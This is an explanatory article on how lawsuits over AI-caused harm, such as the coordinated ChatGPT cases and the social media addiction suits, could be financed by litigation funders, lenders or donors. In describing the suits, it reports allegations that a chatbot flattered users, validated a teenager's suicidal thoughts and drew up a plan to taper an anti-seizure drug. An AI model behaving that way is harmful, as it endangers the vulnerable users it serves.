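# Third-party litigation funding and lawsuits over harm caused by AI

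## Who pays for a lawsuit, and why AI harm suits are expensive

In third-party litigation funding, an investor who is not a party to a lawsuit, or a party's lawyer or insurer, provides money for the suit in exchange for a return. This investor is called the funder. In the United States, funders finance disputes between businesses, advance cash to accident victims and lend to the law firms that represent those victims. Since 2024, lawyers have been filing suits for people who blame an AI system for an injury or a death, and these suits may come to need the same kind of funding.

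There are now many lawsuits over harm caused by AI. In February 2026 a San Francisco judge grouped twelve suits against OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, in *ChatGPT Product Liability Cases* (Superior Court of California, 2026). *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed thirteen more complaints against the company over two days in October. Unlike an attorney general, a bereaved parent has no public budget to pay for a suit. The threat of damages can make a developer more careful only if the developer expects injured people to sue. If they cannot afford to, liability rules may change little about how companies build and test their systems.

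### How an injury suit gets paid for

Injured Americans who hire a lawyer usually agree to a contingency fee rather than an hourly one. The lawyer takes a share of the recovery, commonly about a third, and gets nothing if the client recovers nothing. The lawyer also pays the expenses of the case (filing fees, medical examinations, investigators, expert witnesses) and is reimbursed only if the client recovers money. Garber (2010), in *Alternative Litigation Financing in the United States*, found this arrangement in almost all personal-injury suits by individuals. Each side ordinarily pays its own lawyers and other legal costs, win or lose. Defendants pay from their own funds or through a liability insurer.

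The plaintiff's law firm is therefore already an investor in the case, and it chooses cases by their expected return. It will not take a negative-value claim, one that would cost more to pursue alone than it can be expected to recover. Poor tax advice is among the harms that the attorneys general attribute to ChatGPT. Someone who lost $20,000 that way would have a negative-value claim if the expert evidence cost $100,000. Claims over deaths and severe psychological injuries are worth more. Of the seven plaintiffs or families who petitioned to have the ChatGPT cases grouped, four were suing over a death.

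Plaintiffs who group their claims can share common costs, meaning spending that serves every claim, such as expert work on the defendant's product. In a class action, a few representatives bring one suit that binds everyone in a defined group. In a mass tort, many people press individual injury claims against the same defendants, and the courts handle the claims together without merging them. Someone still has to pay the common costs up front, often years before any payment from the defendant.

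Litigation funding adds a second investor. Much of it is non-recourse, meaning the funder is repaid only from what the claim recovers and loses its money if the claim fails. Loans to law firms usually work differently, and the difference matters a lot for AI cases.

### Garber's three markets

Garber's 2010 paper from the RAND Institute for Civil Justice is still a useful overview of these arrangements. It predates any suits over chatbots, so applying its findings to AI requires inference. Garber prefers the term "alternative litigation financing" because contingency-fee lawyers and insurers, who are also third parties, routinely helped pay for lawsuits long before specialist funders arrived.

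Little systematic data existed, so Garber read the legal and trade literature and funders' websites, and conducted 17 confidential interviews with market participants, lawyers and other experts. Garber then used standard microeconomics to predict the likely effects of each type of funding. These predictions rest mainly on reasoning, with some factual support. Garber identified three active markets, and few companies operated in more than one.

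| Market | Who receives the money | Terms in early 2010 |
|---|---|---|
| Consumer legal funding | An injured person whose case is pending | Non-recourse cash advance; averages of $1,750 and $4,500 at two leading companies; charges of 2 to 4 percent a month fairly common |
| Law-firm loans | A firm that represents injured people | Loan or credit line, typically secured on all the firm's assets, including future fees; interest of around 20 percent a year not uncommon |
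| Investment in business disputes | A company suing another company, or its lawyers | Typically a few million dollars or more, in return for a share of the recovery |

Garber mainly warns that a general claim about the effects of litigation funding is probably wrong for at least one of these markets. One example is the complaint that funding leads to more lawsuits. Garber doubted that consumer legal funding could add many, because it goes to people who already have a lawyer and a case, in amounts that averaged under a tenth of the claim's estimated value. Law-firm loans probably add some, because a firm with more capital can take more clients. But the firm can also spend the money on existing cases or on getting through a bad quarter, and Garber found no way to estimate the net effect.

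Because of that uncertainty, Garber urged lawmakers to prefer rules that would work tolerably well whatever the facts turned out to be. Garber recommended regulating lightly, to avoid stifling competition among funders, and precisely, so that a rule aimed at one pressing problem would not apply to every kind of funding. Garber also cautioned against drawing lessons from Britain or Australia, where losers paid winners' legal costs and lawyers could not charge American-style contingency fees.

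Juridica Investments, a litigation funder that invested in business disputes, helped pay for this study, and one of its people commented on a draft. RAND had the paper peer reviewed and states that its publications do not necessarily reflect sponsors' opinions. Still, the paper recommends light regulation, which a funder would want, and some of its figures for consumer advances came from the chairman of that industry's trade association. Its description of how the three markets differ seems safer to rely on than its policy advice, since anyone can check the description against the contracts.

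RAND published a companion volume the same year, *Third-Party Litigation Funding and Claim Transfer* (McGovern, Rickman and colleagues, 2010). It summarises a June 2009 conference in Santa Monica that brought together academics, funders, and plaintiff and defence lawyers. RAND calls the conference the first on the subject in the United States, which suggests how new the field was when Garber wrote.

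### How much money there is

Twelve years later the data had improved only a little. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), the audit agency of the US Congress, interviewed funders, convened twelve experts and collected figures for 2017 to 2021, but from too few companies to generalise from. The experts told GAO that nobody outside the industry could see its total size or rates of return. GAO's *Third-Party Litigation Financing* (2022) divides the market into commercial and consumer funding. Commercial funding goes to companies or law firms, typically in the millions of dollars. Consumer funding, typically under $10,000, goes to individuals, who spend it on living expenses.

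AdvaMed, the medical device makers' trade association, objected in *Shining a Light On Litigation Financing* (2023) that this division leaves out the most important case. It said GAO had paid too little attention to class actions and mass torts, where the funding goes to the law firms. Device makers are often defendants in such cases and want less funding for them, but they are right about this gap. It matters for AI because the ChatGPT suits are a mass tort.

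The latest market figures have the same gap. The consultancy Westfleet Advisors publishes an annual survey of commercial funders, based on what they report about themselves. Its newest edition counts 39 funders and $2.8 billion of new deals in 2025, according to Bloomberg Law's *Big LitFi Report Is a Bit Skinnier This Year* (2026). That was about 23 percent more than in 2024, with an average deal of $8.1 million, according to Risk & Insurance's *Litigation Finance Capital Commitments Rebound 23% After Two-Year Contraction* (2026). Westfleet no longer publishes the total assets that funders manage, which the previous edition put at $16.1 billion, because it says people misused the number in policy debates. That edition left out consumer funders and those that specialise in financing mass-tort firms, according to Bloomberg Law's *Litigation Finance's New Money Fades in 'Tight' Capital Market*.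 The best-known measure of the industry therefore omitted the two kinds of funder that an injured chatbot user, or that user's lawyer, would be most likely to approach.

Investment funds backed the litigation over 3M's military earplugs and over contaminated water at Camp Lejeune, a Marine Corps base. The two are together expected to pay out close to $30 billion, according to Ivashkiv (2025). In early 2026, an arm of JPMorgan Chase advanced money to two mass-tort firms against fees they were due to receive (Bloomberg Law, *JPMorgan Unit Wades Into Legal Funding*, 2026). The cases behind those fees had already settled, so the bank took much less risk than a funder who backs a claim from the start.

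### What makes an AI case costly

There seems to be no public figure for what a chatbot suit costs, so the nearest figures come from other kinds of litigation. Engstrom (2013), in *Re-Re-Financing Civil Litigation*, cites a median cost of $15,000, including lawyers' fees, for a plaintiff in a federal civil case. Suits that depend on scientific evidence, such as product-defect claims, often have expenses in the low six figures, not counting lawyers' fees. Expenses in a mass tort can reach seven or eight figures, and were nearly $30 million in the litigation over the World Trade Center disaster site. These figures are more than a decade old, but there are fairly concrete reasons to expect a chatbot suit to cost at least as much as a product-defect suit.

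A plaintiff has to prove that the developer breached a duty of care or sold a defective product, and that the breach or defect caused the harm. The ChatGPT plaintiffs allege that OpenAI released its product without reasonable safety testing, and that features such as persistent memory and a tendency to flatter fostered psychological dependence. OpenAI holds the test results, records of design decisions and internal warnings that would prove or disprove this. The plaintiffs have to obtain this evidence through discovery, the stage at which each side must produce its documents and witnesses, and then need someone with technical training to interpret it. In their petition to the Superior Court of California, they predicted discovery of "terabytes of electronically stored data" and depositions of numerous corporate and expert witnesses. They had a reason to stress the difficulty, since they were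 asking the court to classify the cases as complex, but OpenAI supported the request and the judge agreed.

Proving causation requires a different kind of expert. Adam Raine was 16 when he died by suicide, and his parents allege that ChatGPT had validated his most harmful thoughts. OpenAI disputes the cause of his death. *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* (Calvert, 2026) reports that the company points to problems that predated his use of the product and says the chatbot directed him to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times. To answer this, the parents' lawyers will probably need psychiatric evidence about Adam himself. The suit described in Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* calls for a neurologist instead, because the parents allege that the chatbot drew up a schedule for their daughter to taper off her anti-seizure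 drug.

This limits what the plaintiffs can save by coordinating their cases. All twelve can use the same expert study of the model, but each plaintiff's medical history is useful in only one case. The litigation against social media companies, which is further along, has reached its bellwether trials, test trials of single claims that both sides use to estimate what the rest are worth. The parties have fought over whether jurors should hear about alleged domestic violence in the teenage plaintiffs' homes, according to Law360's *Social Media Cos., Teens Spar Over Evidence Ahead Of Trials*. Each such dispute adds hours and witnesses to one plaintiff's case.

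Grouping cases can also delay them. The San Francisco judge paused all twelve cases until a coordinating trial judge was in place, and two sets of plaintiffs, including the Raine family, had opposed coordination. Delay is expensive for a firm that has borrowed at 20 percent a year, because compound interest doubles the debt in about four years.

### Law that no appeal court has settled

Unsettled law makes AI harm suits more expensive because lawyers must brief questions that a car-crash case would never raise. In RAND's 2024 primer on US tort liability for large-scale AI damage, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Gregory Smith and Conor Downey explain that AI developers have the same duty to take reasonable care as anyone else, but find substantial uncertainty about how courts will apply existing doctrine to AI developers. If the harm is very large, a developer may also be judgment-proof, meaning unable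 to pay the full damages a court could award.

One open question is whether a chatbot is a product. Strict product liability lets a plaintiff win by proving a defect, without proving that the maker was careless. If the chatbot is a service, that route may close, and the plaintiff has to show what the developer knew and failed to do, which means more discovery. The leading decision is *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a Florida mother's suit over her son's death after he used the Character.AI companion app. In 2025 a federal trial judge treated the app as a product so far as the alleged defects lay in its design, and let the claim go forward, as Edwards, Saxon and Harmon (2025) explain in *Is an AI Chatbot a "Product"?*

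Free speech is the larger danger for plaintiffs. Calvert believes the First Amendment protects what a chatbot writes, and argues that if it does, most injury claims would fail unless the plaintiff could meet the very demanding test for incitement to violence. The *Garcia* judge was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", but she was ruling at an early stage and other courts need not follow her. By January 2026 the parties were moving towards a settlement, which would leave both questions for the next plaintiff to litigate. A law firm could spend several hundred thousand dollars on a sympathetic case and lose on a legal point unrelated to the client's injury.

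Some cases also raise the question of whether an AI company is liable for crimes its users commit. OpenAI has asked a federal court to dismiss a suit over the 2025 shooting at Florida State University, arguing that it could not have known the gunman's plans and had no duty to warn (Law360, *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*).

### Why loans to law firms matter most

Nearly all of these costs fall on the contingency-fee firm. A cash advance of a few thousand dollars may keep an injured person housed until the case ends, but it will not pay for an expert report on how a company trained its model. To help someone litigate better against an AI developer, funding will mostly have to reach the lawyers. This conclusion follows from Garber's account of who pays for what, though Garber did not write about AI.

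Tobacco litigation shows how much the lawyers' capital can matter. Engstrom recounts that smokers and their families brought more than 800 claims between 1954 and 1994, mostly through lawyers working alone. The cigarette companies overwhelmed those lawyers with motions and depositions and paid nothing. They kept winning until a coalition of plaintiffs' firms pooled its money and expertise.

Pooling is still common, but firms can now borrow instead. Banks had long lent to plaintiffs' lawyers against the lawyers' personal assets. From the mid-1990s, specialist lenders offered larger sums at roughly 15 to 20 percent a year, and one reported an average credit line of $1.5 million. In New York alone, more than 250 law firms borrowed against pending cases between 2000 and 2010. A firm must repay its loan even if the case fails, so a firm that borrows for an AI suit still bears the financial risk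 of losing the case.

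## Judging whether a funder would back an AI harm suit

The law firm or funder bearing that risk will want to know beforehand whether the case is likely to be profitable. That depends on the legal theory, the evidence, the likely recovery, the cost, the time until payment and the defendant's ability to pay.

### What a funder looks at

The legal theory comes first, because a judge can end a case on a point of law before anyone hears the evidence. Courts still haven't settled whether a chatbot counts as a product or whether the First Amendment protects its output. Plaintiffs have done better on Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law that protects online companies from liability for what their users post and has long made suits over social media hard to bring to trial. Stan (2026), in *The lawsuits that could give AI its Big Tobacco moment*, reports that courts have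 rejected this defence for chatbots. The defence fits chatbots poorly because their replies come from the company's own system.

The developer holds much of the evidence, so a funder who invests early is betting on documents that nobody on the plaintiff's side has read. Opinions can change quickly once those documents come out. In Bloomberg Government's *Social Media Addiction Suit Gets Boost From Litigation Funder* (2026), Jacob Malherbe, whose agency advertises for mass-tort firms, said there was a lot of scepticism about the social media addiction cases at first, but the companies' internal documents changed many people's minds.

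The likely recovery depends on how severe the injury is and on what juries have awarded or defendants have paid for similar injuries. Cost matters most when a plaintiff sues alone. How long a suit will take is harder to predict than its cost or the recovery. The litigation over Johnson & Johnson's talcum powder, for example, has gone on for more than a decade.

A defendant's ability to pay is a smaller worry, at least for injuries to individuals. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, agreed in 2025 to pay $1.5 billion to settle a copyright class action, according to *Landmark Agreement with Anthropic Submitted for Court Approval* (2025), a statement by Lieff Cabraser, one of the firms representing the class. Damages from a catastrophe, however, could leave a developer unable to pay the judgment, and a funder might then recover little or nothing. Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint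 for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) cites a warning in the registration statement for Anthropic's shares that the harm from a catastrophic AI incident might exceed what the whole insurance industry could underwrite.

### The arithmetic

A simple inequality combines the six:

p × s × R ≥ C × (1 + r)^T

Here p is the chance of recovering anything, R is the size of the recovery, and s is the combined share of it that goes to the financiers, meaning the law firm and any funder. C is the cost, r is the yearly return the financiers require, and T is the number of years until payment. The left side is the amount the financiers can expect to receive, and the right side is the amount they need, given how long their money is tied up. The legal theory and the evidence both affect p, and the defendant's ability to pay limits R.

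The numbers in this table are assumptions, chosen to show how the inequality behaves. They treat the whole cost as spent at the start.

| | One claim | 1,000 claims, paid after 4 years | 1,000 claims, paid after 8 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recovery if successful (R) | $6 million | $1 billion ($1 million each) | $1 billion ($1 million each) |
| Chance of recovery (p) | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Financiers' share (s) | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
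| Total cost (C) | $3 million | $80 million | $80 million |
| Required yearly return (r) | 25% | 25% | 25% |
| Years to payment (T) | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| Expected receipts | $1.2 million | $200 million | $200 million |
| Receipts needed | $7.3 million | $195 million | $477 million |

A funder would lose money on the single claim even if the plaintiff were certain to win and the defendant paid at once, because it would get back $2.4 million on the $3 million it put in. With these odds and a four-year wait, the claim would be worth financing only if it cost less than about $490,000.

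Grouping helps because the plaintiffs share the common costs. The cost per claim falls from $3 million to $80,000, so the group passes even though each claim is worth only a sixth as much. But it passes narrowly, and a six-week delay would eliminate the margin. If the case took eight years, even a guaranteed win would not be enough, because the financiers would receive 40 percent of $1 billion, or $400 million, and they need $477 million.

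Assuming the whole cost is spent on the first day is strict, because lawyers spend money throughout a case. If they spent the $80 million in equal amounts at the start of each year, the group would still pass if the case lasted six years, but fail if it lasted seven. If the financiers would also accept 15 percent a year, it would pass at eight. So a long case needs patient investors, and there may be few of them.

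The inequality uses average results and doesn't account for how far actual results could stray from them. If the thousand claims succeeded or failed independently, like coin tosses, the financiers' share would almost certainly land within $20 million of the expected $200 million. But AI claims share legal questions, so their outcomes are not independent. If one appeal ruling on free speech decided all of them, the financiers would receive either $400 million or nothing. The average would be the same, but a funder would probably demand a higher return or invest less because of the added risk.

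### The social media cases as a test

The nearest real case is the litigation over social media addiction, in which young people and their families allege that companies designed their platforms to be addictive. The Social Media Victims Law Center, a Seattle law firm, represents more than 1,200 of the parties. Bloomberg Government reports that, according to public records, the firm has had a funding arrangement with Flashlight Capital since June 2024. The report doesn't give the amount or the terms.

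Flashlight, a vehicle of the Connecticut litigation funder TRGP Capital, aims to combine litigation finance with social benefit. TRGP's founder, Michael Rozen, said in 2024 that Flashlight would take a smaller percentage of awards and back riskier, less lucrative cases. That means a lower s and a lower p in the inequality. Unless such cases are unusually cheap or quick, an investor who accepts both must settle for a lower return. Bloomberg Government reads the investment as a sign that financiers believe the cases have merit and could pay well. That seems too strong, given that Flashlight set out to take cases other funders would decline.

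Others in the business were more cautious in early March 2026, while the first trial was under way. Martin Shellist of Virage Capital Management, a funder with no stake in the litigation, called the cases very novel and said "you can't look back to 50 years of jurisprudence" to judge their merit. He wanted to see which theories were winning and whether settlements were taking shape, and he suspected the litigation would take five to eight years to settle fully. Steve Nober, whose marketing company pairs funders with law firms, had seen little funder involvement, largely because of Section 230. Malherbe had noticed a jump in funders' interest in January, after Snap and TikTok settled with the first plaintiff before her trial.

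That plaintiff, a 20-year-old woman known in court as K.G.M., won on 25 March. The jury awarded her $3 million in compensatory damages and $3 million in punitive damages, with Meta responsible for 70 percent of the total and Google for the rest (Michigan Public, *Jury orders Meta and Google to pay woman $6 million*, 2026). Her lawyers had avoided Section 230 by challenging features such as infinite scroll and autoplay rather than users' posts. On 9 June Judge Carolyn Kuhl refused the companies a new trial and agreed that Section 230 does not cover their design choices (Insurance Journal, *Google and Meta Denied New Trial in Youth Social Media Addiction Case*, 2026). Both companies filed notices of appeal in July (ABC News, *YouTube joins Meta in appealing jury verdict over users' social media addiction*, 2026). Meta argues that the plaintiff's theory evades the First Amendment as well as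 Section 230, so the appeal could also matter to chatbot plaintiffs.

At the 40 percent assumed above, K.G.M.'s lawyers and their backers would receive $2.4 million if the award survives. A five-week trial against two of the world's largest companies may well have cost more. The bellwether verdict is worth more to an investor as a guide to the firm's other claims than for the fee itself.

So far, the bellwether cases give funders little guidance on what the remaining cases are worth. Bansal (2026) reports in *Social Media Addiction Cases Are Settling Before Trial. What Does It Mean?* that more of the bellwether cases have settled than have reached trial. In July three companies settled with the next plaintiff, who then dropped her case against Meta. In the autumn all four companies settled with two more teenagers, on confidential terms. The law professor Gregory Dickinson told Bansal that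 every such settlement leaves both sides with less information for valuing the remaining cases. There are more than 3,000 of those in the California proceeding and more than 3,000 in a parallel federal one. Meta has also agreed to pay state attorneys general up to $17.1 billion. This shows that it can pay, but the private plaintiffs' funders have no claim on that money.

Shellist's estimate of the wait weakens the case for funding the worked example. If the wait is five years and the cost is paid up front, the thousand claims would need to bring in $244 million, but the expected recovery is $200 million. Flashlight invested almost two years before Shellist spoke, so it may wait longer between its first outlay and its last payment than Shellist's range suggests.

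The Social Media Victims Law Center also sues AI developers. Gibson's *New lawsuits allege OpenAI negligence* (2026) reports that it is co-counsel in one of three suits that Tech Justice Law, a legal advocacy organisation, filed against OpenAI in San Francisco in October 2026. Tech Justice Law (2026) says the suits concern the death of a 15-year-old and harm to users' mental health. In its June statement, *Court Denies Meta and Google's Bid to Overturn Historic K.G.M. Verdict* (2026), the Social Media Victims Law Center says it represents parents of children harmed by "social media and AI platforms".

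Public records do not show Flashlight's money going to the AI suits. It could still help them indirectly, since a firm with outside money for one group of cases has more of its own money to spend on another. Without the contract, it is impossible to tell whether Flashlight's money helps the AI suits.

### Which AI harms suit an investor

Suits over deaths and serious injuries linked to chatbots are the best fit for funders. Each claim may be worth millions, and the plaintiffs can share common costs. By December 2026 there were 33 coordinated suits against OpenAI, according to The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026), up from twelve in February. If each were worth as much as K.G.M.'s and the table's other assumptions held, a funder could justify spending about $16 million on the group if payment came in four years, or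 under $7 million if it came in eight. Mass torts have cost that much and more, so a funder would want either more claims or a fairly quick settlement. More claims would also raise the total cost, because causation has to be proved for each plaintiff.

When many people each lose a small amount, they need a class action to recover it. If one automated system replaces many human decision makers, everyone it harms may have the same complaint, which has already helped plaintiffs bring group claims over rental pricing, consumer finance and home insurance. The Anthropic copyright settlement shows how much a shared complaint can be worth. It covers roughly 500,000 works at about $3,000 each, according to Lieff Cabraser. An author with one book could hardly have sued alone for $3,000.

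Claims over chatbot advice are harder to combine into a class action, because chatbots say something different to each user. A thousand people who lost money on ChatGPT's tax advice would have received different advice, relied on it to different degrees and lost different sums. A court may well decide that they have too little in common to form a class, leaving a funder with a thousand claims that would each cost more to litigate than they could recover. A class has better prospects when the complaint concerns something the developer did to everyone. The proposed class action over information collected from children, which Bernard and Hendrix list among October's filings against OpenAI, may be of this kind if the company collected the information in the same way from each child.

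Legislators could change which claims qualify for funding. A law that made developers liable for discrimination by businesses using their tools would let everyone affected base their claims on the developer's conduct. A law that penalised the use of an unlawful tool, without requiring proof that it changed the outcome for each person, would remove the need for much of the individual evidence. Statistics might show that an algorithm disadvantages a group even though no single member can prove an injury, and a claim on behalf of the group may then be the only one available.

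Lawsuits to prevent a future catastrophe are unsuitable for investors. On 12 November 2026 four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI companies under California's unfair competition law. Swenson (2026), in *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*, reports that they want a judge to stop the companies from developing or deploying new AI models. The title of the complaint by Irreplaceable Education Fund and the other plaintiffs lists the remedy as injunctive relief, a court order to do or stop doing something. Neither the title nor Swenson's report mentions damages. With no damages to share, R is zero, so the inequality cannot hold whatever the other terms are. Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?*, published two months earlier, reports that lawyers doubted such suits could work.

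Donors can still pay for a suit like this, and the plaintiffs are all organisations of the kind that donors support. Investors fund suits over harm that has already happened to people a court can identify, against a company that can still pay. The worst outcomes that AI developers warn about don't meet these conditions, because there are no damages to claim before a catastrophe, and afterwards the developer may have too little money left to pay them.

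### Cheaper litigation

AI tools may be lowering C. They are well suited to mass torts because the defendant hands over millions of documents and thousands of plaintiffs each have medical records. Asim Badaruzzaman, who co-leads a mass-tort practice, said in Bloomberg Government's *AI Is Disrupting Mass Torts With the Promise of Lower Costs* (2026) that his firm used to send thousands of pages of records to a consultant to put in chronological order, and that software now does this in minutes. Other tools search the defendant's documents for connections, answer clients' routine questions and flag claims that look fraudulent or incomplete.

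Funders use such tools too. Mustang Litigation Funding selects cases with software from Theo AI, a startup that says its tool is 95.6 percent accurate. That figure deserves some suspicion, and it may not apply to chatbot suits, because the tool looks for patterns in past litigation and has few past AI suits to learn from. Theo AI also sells to the legal departments of large companies, so defendants could use the tool as well.

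Most of the people who describe these savings sell the tools, and none gives a total for a whole case. At a required return of 25 percent, cutting the cost by a fifth lets a case run one year longer and still satisfy the inequality. The cost of the thousand claims, if spent up front, would have to fall by 58 percent, to about $34 million, for them to pass at eight years. Document review and medical chronologies can provide part of that saving. The cost of expert testimony, depositions and weeks of trial will probably fall more slowly, and AI harm suits need a lot of all three.

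### Where investors are putting their money

Some funders have stopped taking new cases. Law360's *Litigation Funders' Retreat Signals Shift To Private Credit* reports that Litigation Capital Management became the latest in October 2026, and suggests that investors may be changing how they finance legal claims rather than losing interest in them. The investment firm Aperture Investors, for example, is expanding its litigation finance business to $1 billion, mostly in direct loans to plaintiffs' firms, according to Law360's *Aperture Expands Litigation Finance Platform To $1B*. The retreat is not general, since commercial funders signed more new deals in 2025 than in 2024.

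For AI suits, the type of funding matters more than the total amount available. A non-recourse funder is repaid only if the case succeeds, so it has to believe in that particular case, and in March 2026 Bloomberg Government described a mass-tort market with long delays and few new cases. A lender whose loan is secured on all of a law firm's fees can be less selective, because it can expect repayment from car-crash and drug cases even if the chatbot suits fail. The firm then has to judge whether the AI suit is worth the risk to its other fees. Firms with a steady income from other work are therefore best placed to borrow for an AI suit.

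## Choosing a funding arrangement and keeping it lawful

A law firm that wants to bring an AI suit without risking its other income needs an outsider to share the risk. A litigation funder will do that for a large return, and a donor may do it without asking for a return. The injured client can also separately take a small cash advance. These choices determine how much of a settlement the client receives and can affect who decides whether to accept it.

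### Four sources of money

| | Who loses if the case fails | Who gets paid first | Cost | Influence over the case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law-firm loan | The firm, which still owes the debt | The lender, out of the firm's fees | About 15 to 20 percent a year | Mostly indirect: mounting interest gives the firm a reason to settle early |
| Non-recourse funding of the case | The funder | Usually the funder, ahead of the client | A share of the recovery, or a multiple of the sum invested | Depends on the contract, which may include a veto over settlement |
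| Cash advance to the plaintiff | The funder | The lawyer, then the funder, then the client | Often 2 to 4 percent a month | Little directly, but the debt can swallow a modest offer |
| Donation | The donor | Nobody has to repay the donor | Nothing | The donor chooses which cases to support |

Garber and Engstrom reported these prices for loans and advances more than a decade ago, so current prices may differ. The average commercial deal in 2025 was $8.1 million, so non-recourse money for a single injury claim is hard to find. A funder is more likely to back a group of chatbot claims through the firm that holds them.

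Donations offer clients the best terms, but they are scarce. The International Legal Finance Association (2025), the funders' trade body, lists nonprofits' pro bono financing among existing forms of outside funding. Donors tend to want a precedent or a public trial, so a confidential settlement may disappoint them. The client can still accept one, because lawyers' professional rules leave that decision to the client, whoever is paying.

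### Dividing a $1 million settlement

Suppose a family settles a chatbot claim for $1 million, four years after its law firm spent $100,000 on the case. The firm charges 40 percent, and the family also reimburses any expenses the firm paid. If the firm borrowed the $100,000, it owes compound interest at 20 percent a year and cannot charge the family for that interest. If the family signed with a non-recourse funder instead, the funder paid the $100,000 and collects three times that amount from the family's share. These terms are assumptions, and real contracts vary a lot.

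| | Firm borrows | Family signs with a funder | Donor pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Family | $500,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| Law firm, after repaying any loan | $293,000 | $400,000 | $400,000 |
| Lender or funder | $207,000 | $300,000 | $0 |

Compared with borrowing, bringing in a funder leaves the firm $107,000 better off and the family $200,000 worse off. The firm also avoids a $207,000 debt if the case fails. The firm will probably advise the family on how to pay for the suit, so the family has good reason to get a second opinion.

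The funder is not being especially greedy. With even odds of success, tripling its money in four years would earn it about 11 percent a year on average, so it would probably charge the family more for a riskier case. A cash advance would reduce the family's share further. An advance of $4,500 at 3 percent a month, compounded, would grow to about $18,600 in four years.

The firm itself could also sign with the funder and pay the $300,000 from its receipts, which would leave the family with $500,000 and the firm with $200,000. But most states forbid lawyers to share fees with non-lawyers. The New York City Bar's ethics committee concluded in 2018 that this rule covers funding that a lawyer repays only if the fees come in. Others disagree, and such deals are common, so a firm should check its state's position before signing.

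### When the funder and the client disagree about settling

On the same assumptions, an offer of $500,000 would give the lawyers $200,000, the funder $300,000 and the family nothing. The funder would want to accept because it could not earn more than $300,000 however long the family held out. A funder entitled to a percentage of the recovery might instead want to wait for a better offer while the family needed the money.

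Sysco, a large American food distributor, had a dispute of this second kind with Burford Capital, the world's largest litigation funder. Burford had put about $140 million into Sysco's price-fixing suits against its meat suppliers. In 2022 Sysco wanted to accept an early settlement, but Burford vetoed it because it thought the amount was too low. Burford had obtained this veto, which was not in the original contract, earlier that year after accusing Sysco of breaching their agreement by handing some of the claims to customers. The two companies fought in arbitration and in court until 2023, when Sysco transferred its claims to a Burford affiliate, Carina Ventures.

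One of the chicken cases reached a federal appeals court in 2026. In a concurring opinion, Judge Maldonado wrote that Sysco was about to finalise a settlement with the producer Pilgrim's when "Burford wrested total control over the settlement of Sysco's claims." *A Revised Proposal* (2026), by Lawyers for Civil Justice and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce Institute for Legal Reform, quotes this passage and argues for compulsory disclosure of funding. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Comments on Third-Party Litigation Funding* (2026) also accuses Burford of trapping Sysco in a lawsuit it wanted to settle.

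A bereaved family could certainly lose control of its claims if a company with Sysco's legal department could. The family may also want things that a funder cannot take a share of, such as a change to the chatbot or the release of internal documents. But Burford's veto followed an alleged breach, so the dispute is weak evidence of how often funders get a veto at the outset.

Lawyers for Civil Justice is a coalition of corporations, law firms and defence lawyers' organisations that speaks for corporate defendants. In September 2025 it sent federal rule-makers an analysis of nine publicly available funding contracts, arguing that funding can significantly affect decisions and outcomes in litigation, according to the law firm Dechert (2025). The coalition says the contracts let funders control or influence litigation and settlement to varying degrees. Opponents of compulsory disclosure say it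 cherry-picked the contracts. The coalition replies that nobody has disputed their authenticity or produced a large set of contracts that look different.

Nine contracts can establish that such clauses exist, but not how common they are. Some funding contracts become public only because the parties got into a dispute, so a sample of public contracts would look worse than funding contracts in general.

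Funders say they are passive investors. Burford's chief executive, Christopher Bogart, told the rule-makers in 2017 that its practice was not to obtain any contractual right to control a client's decisions. The funders' trade association says its members "do not control litigation strategy". Critics point to a 2025 presentation in which Burford told investors about its part in "case management". Both descriptions could be true of most cases, since a funder can review budgets and offer advice without having a veto over the client's decisions. But in 2022 Burford obtained a contractual right to some control over the decisions of one client, Sysco.

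A funder's influence can also help a plaintiff. In *Whose Claim Is This Anyway?* (2011), the law professor Maya Steinitz argued that an experienced funder can strengthen a one-time plaintiff's bargaining position against a company that defends lawsuits all the time. In *Opaque Capital and Mass Tort Financing* (2023), Samir Parikh is more worried about mass torts, where a funder can influence the law firm without the injured clients knowing. A family suing a chatbot developer is in both situations. It would benefit from a funder who keeps it from settling for too little, provided the funder gains from the same settlements that the family does.

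In the funding contract, the family's lawyers can refuse to give the funder a veto over settlement and state that the family alone decides whether to settle. They can also cap the funder's return at a percentage of what the family would otherwise receive, so that a low settlement never leaves the family with nothing. A funder will charge more for these terms or turn the case down.

### Old bans and new state laws

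English common law prohibited maintenance, which means paying for a stranger's lawsuit, and champerty, which means doing so for a share of the winnings. Judges feared that rich outsiders would stir up litigation and corrupt it. American states adopted these bans to varying degrees. Courts in Massachusetts and Minnesota have abolished champerty. California never adopted it, which helps the plaintiffs in the ChatGPT cases coordinated in San Francisco.

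In a state that still bans outsiders from funding a lawsuit for a share of the winnings, a court may refuse to enforce the funding contract, and the funder could lose its money even if the plaintiff wins. Defenders of the ban think it keeps speculators from taking over other people's disputes, as some would say the funder Burford did. But a contingency-fee lawyer also pays for a client's suit in return for a share of the winnings, and every state allows this in injury cases.

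State legislatures have begun to regulate funders directly. Georgia's 2025 law requires funders to register with the state, forbids them to direct a plaintiff's decisions, and bars those tied to foreign adversaries. It also lets defendants use discovery to see larger funding agreements. A Georgia family could still get funding for a chatbot suit, and could rely on the law if the funder tried to block a settlement. But the developer could learn the terms of the funding, and some funders may decide that a small number of AI claims in one state is not worth registering for.

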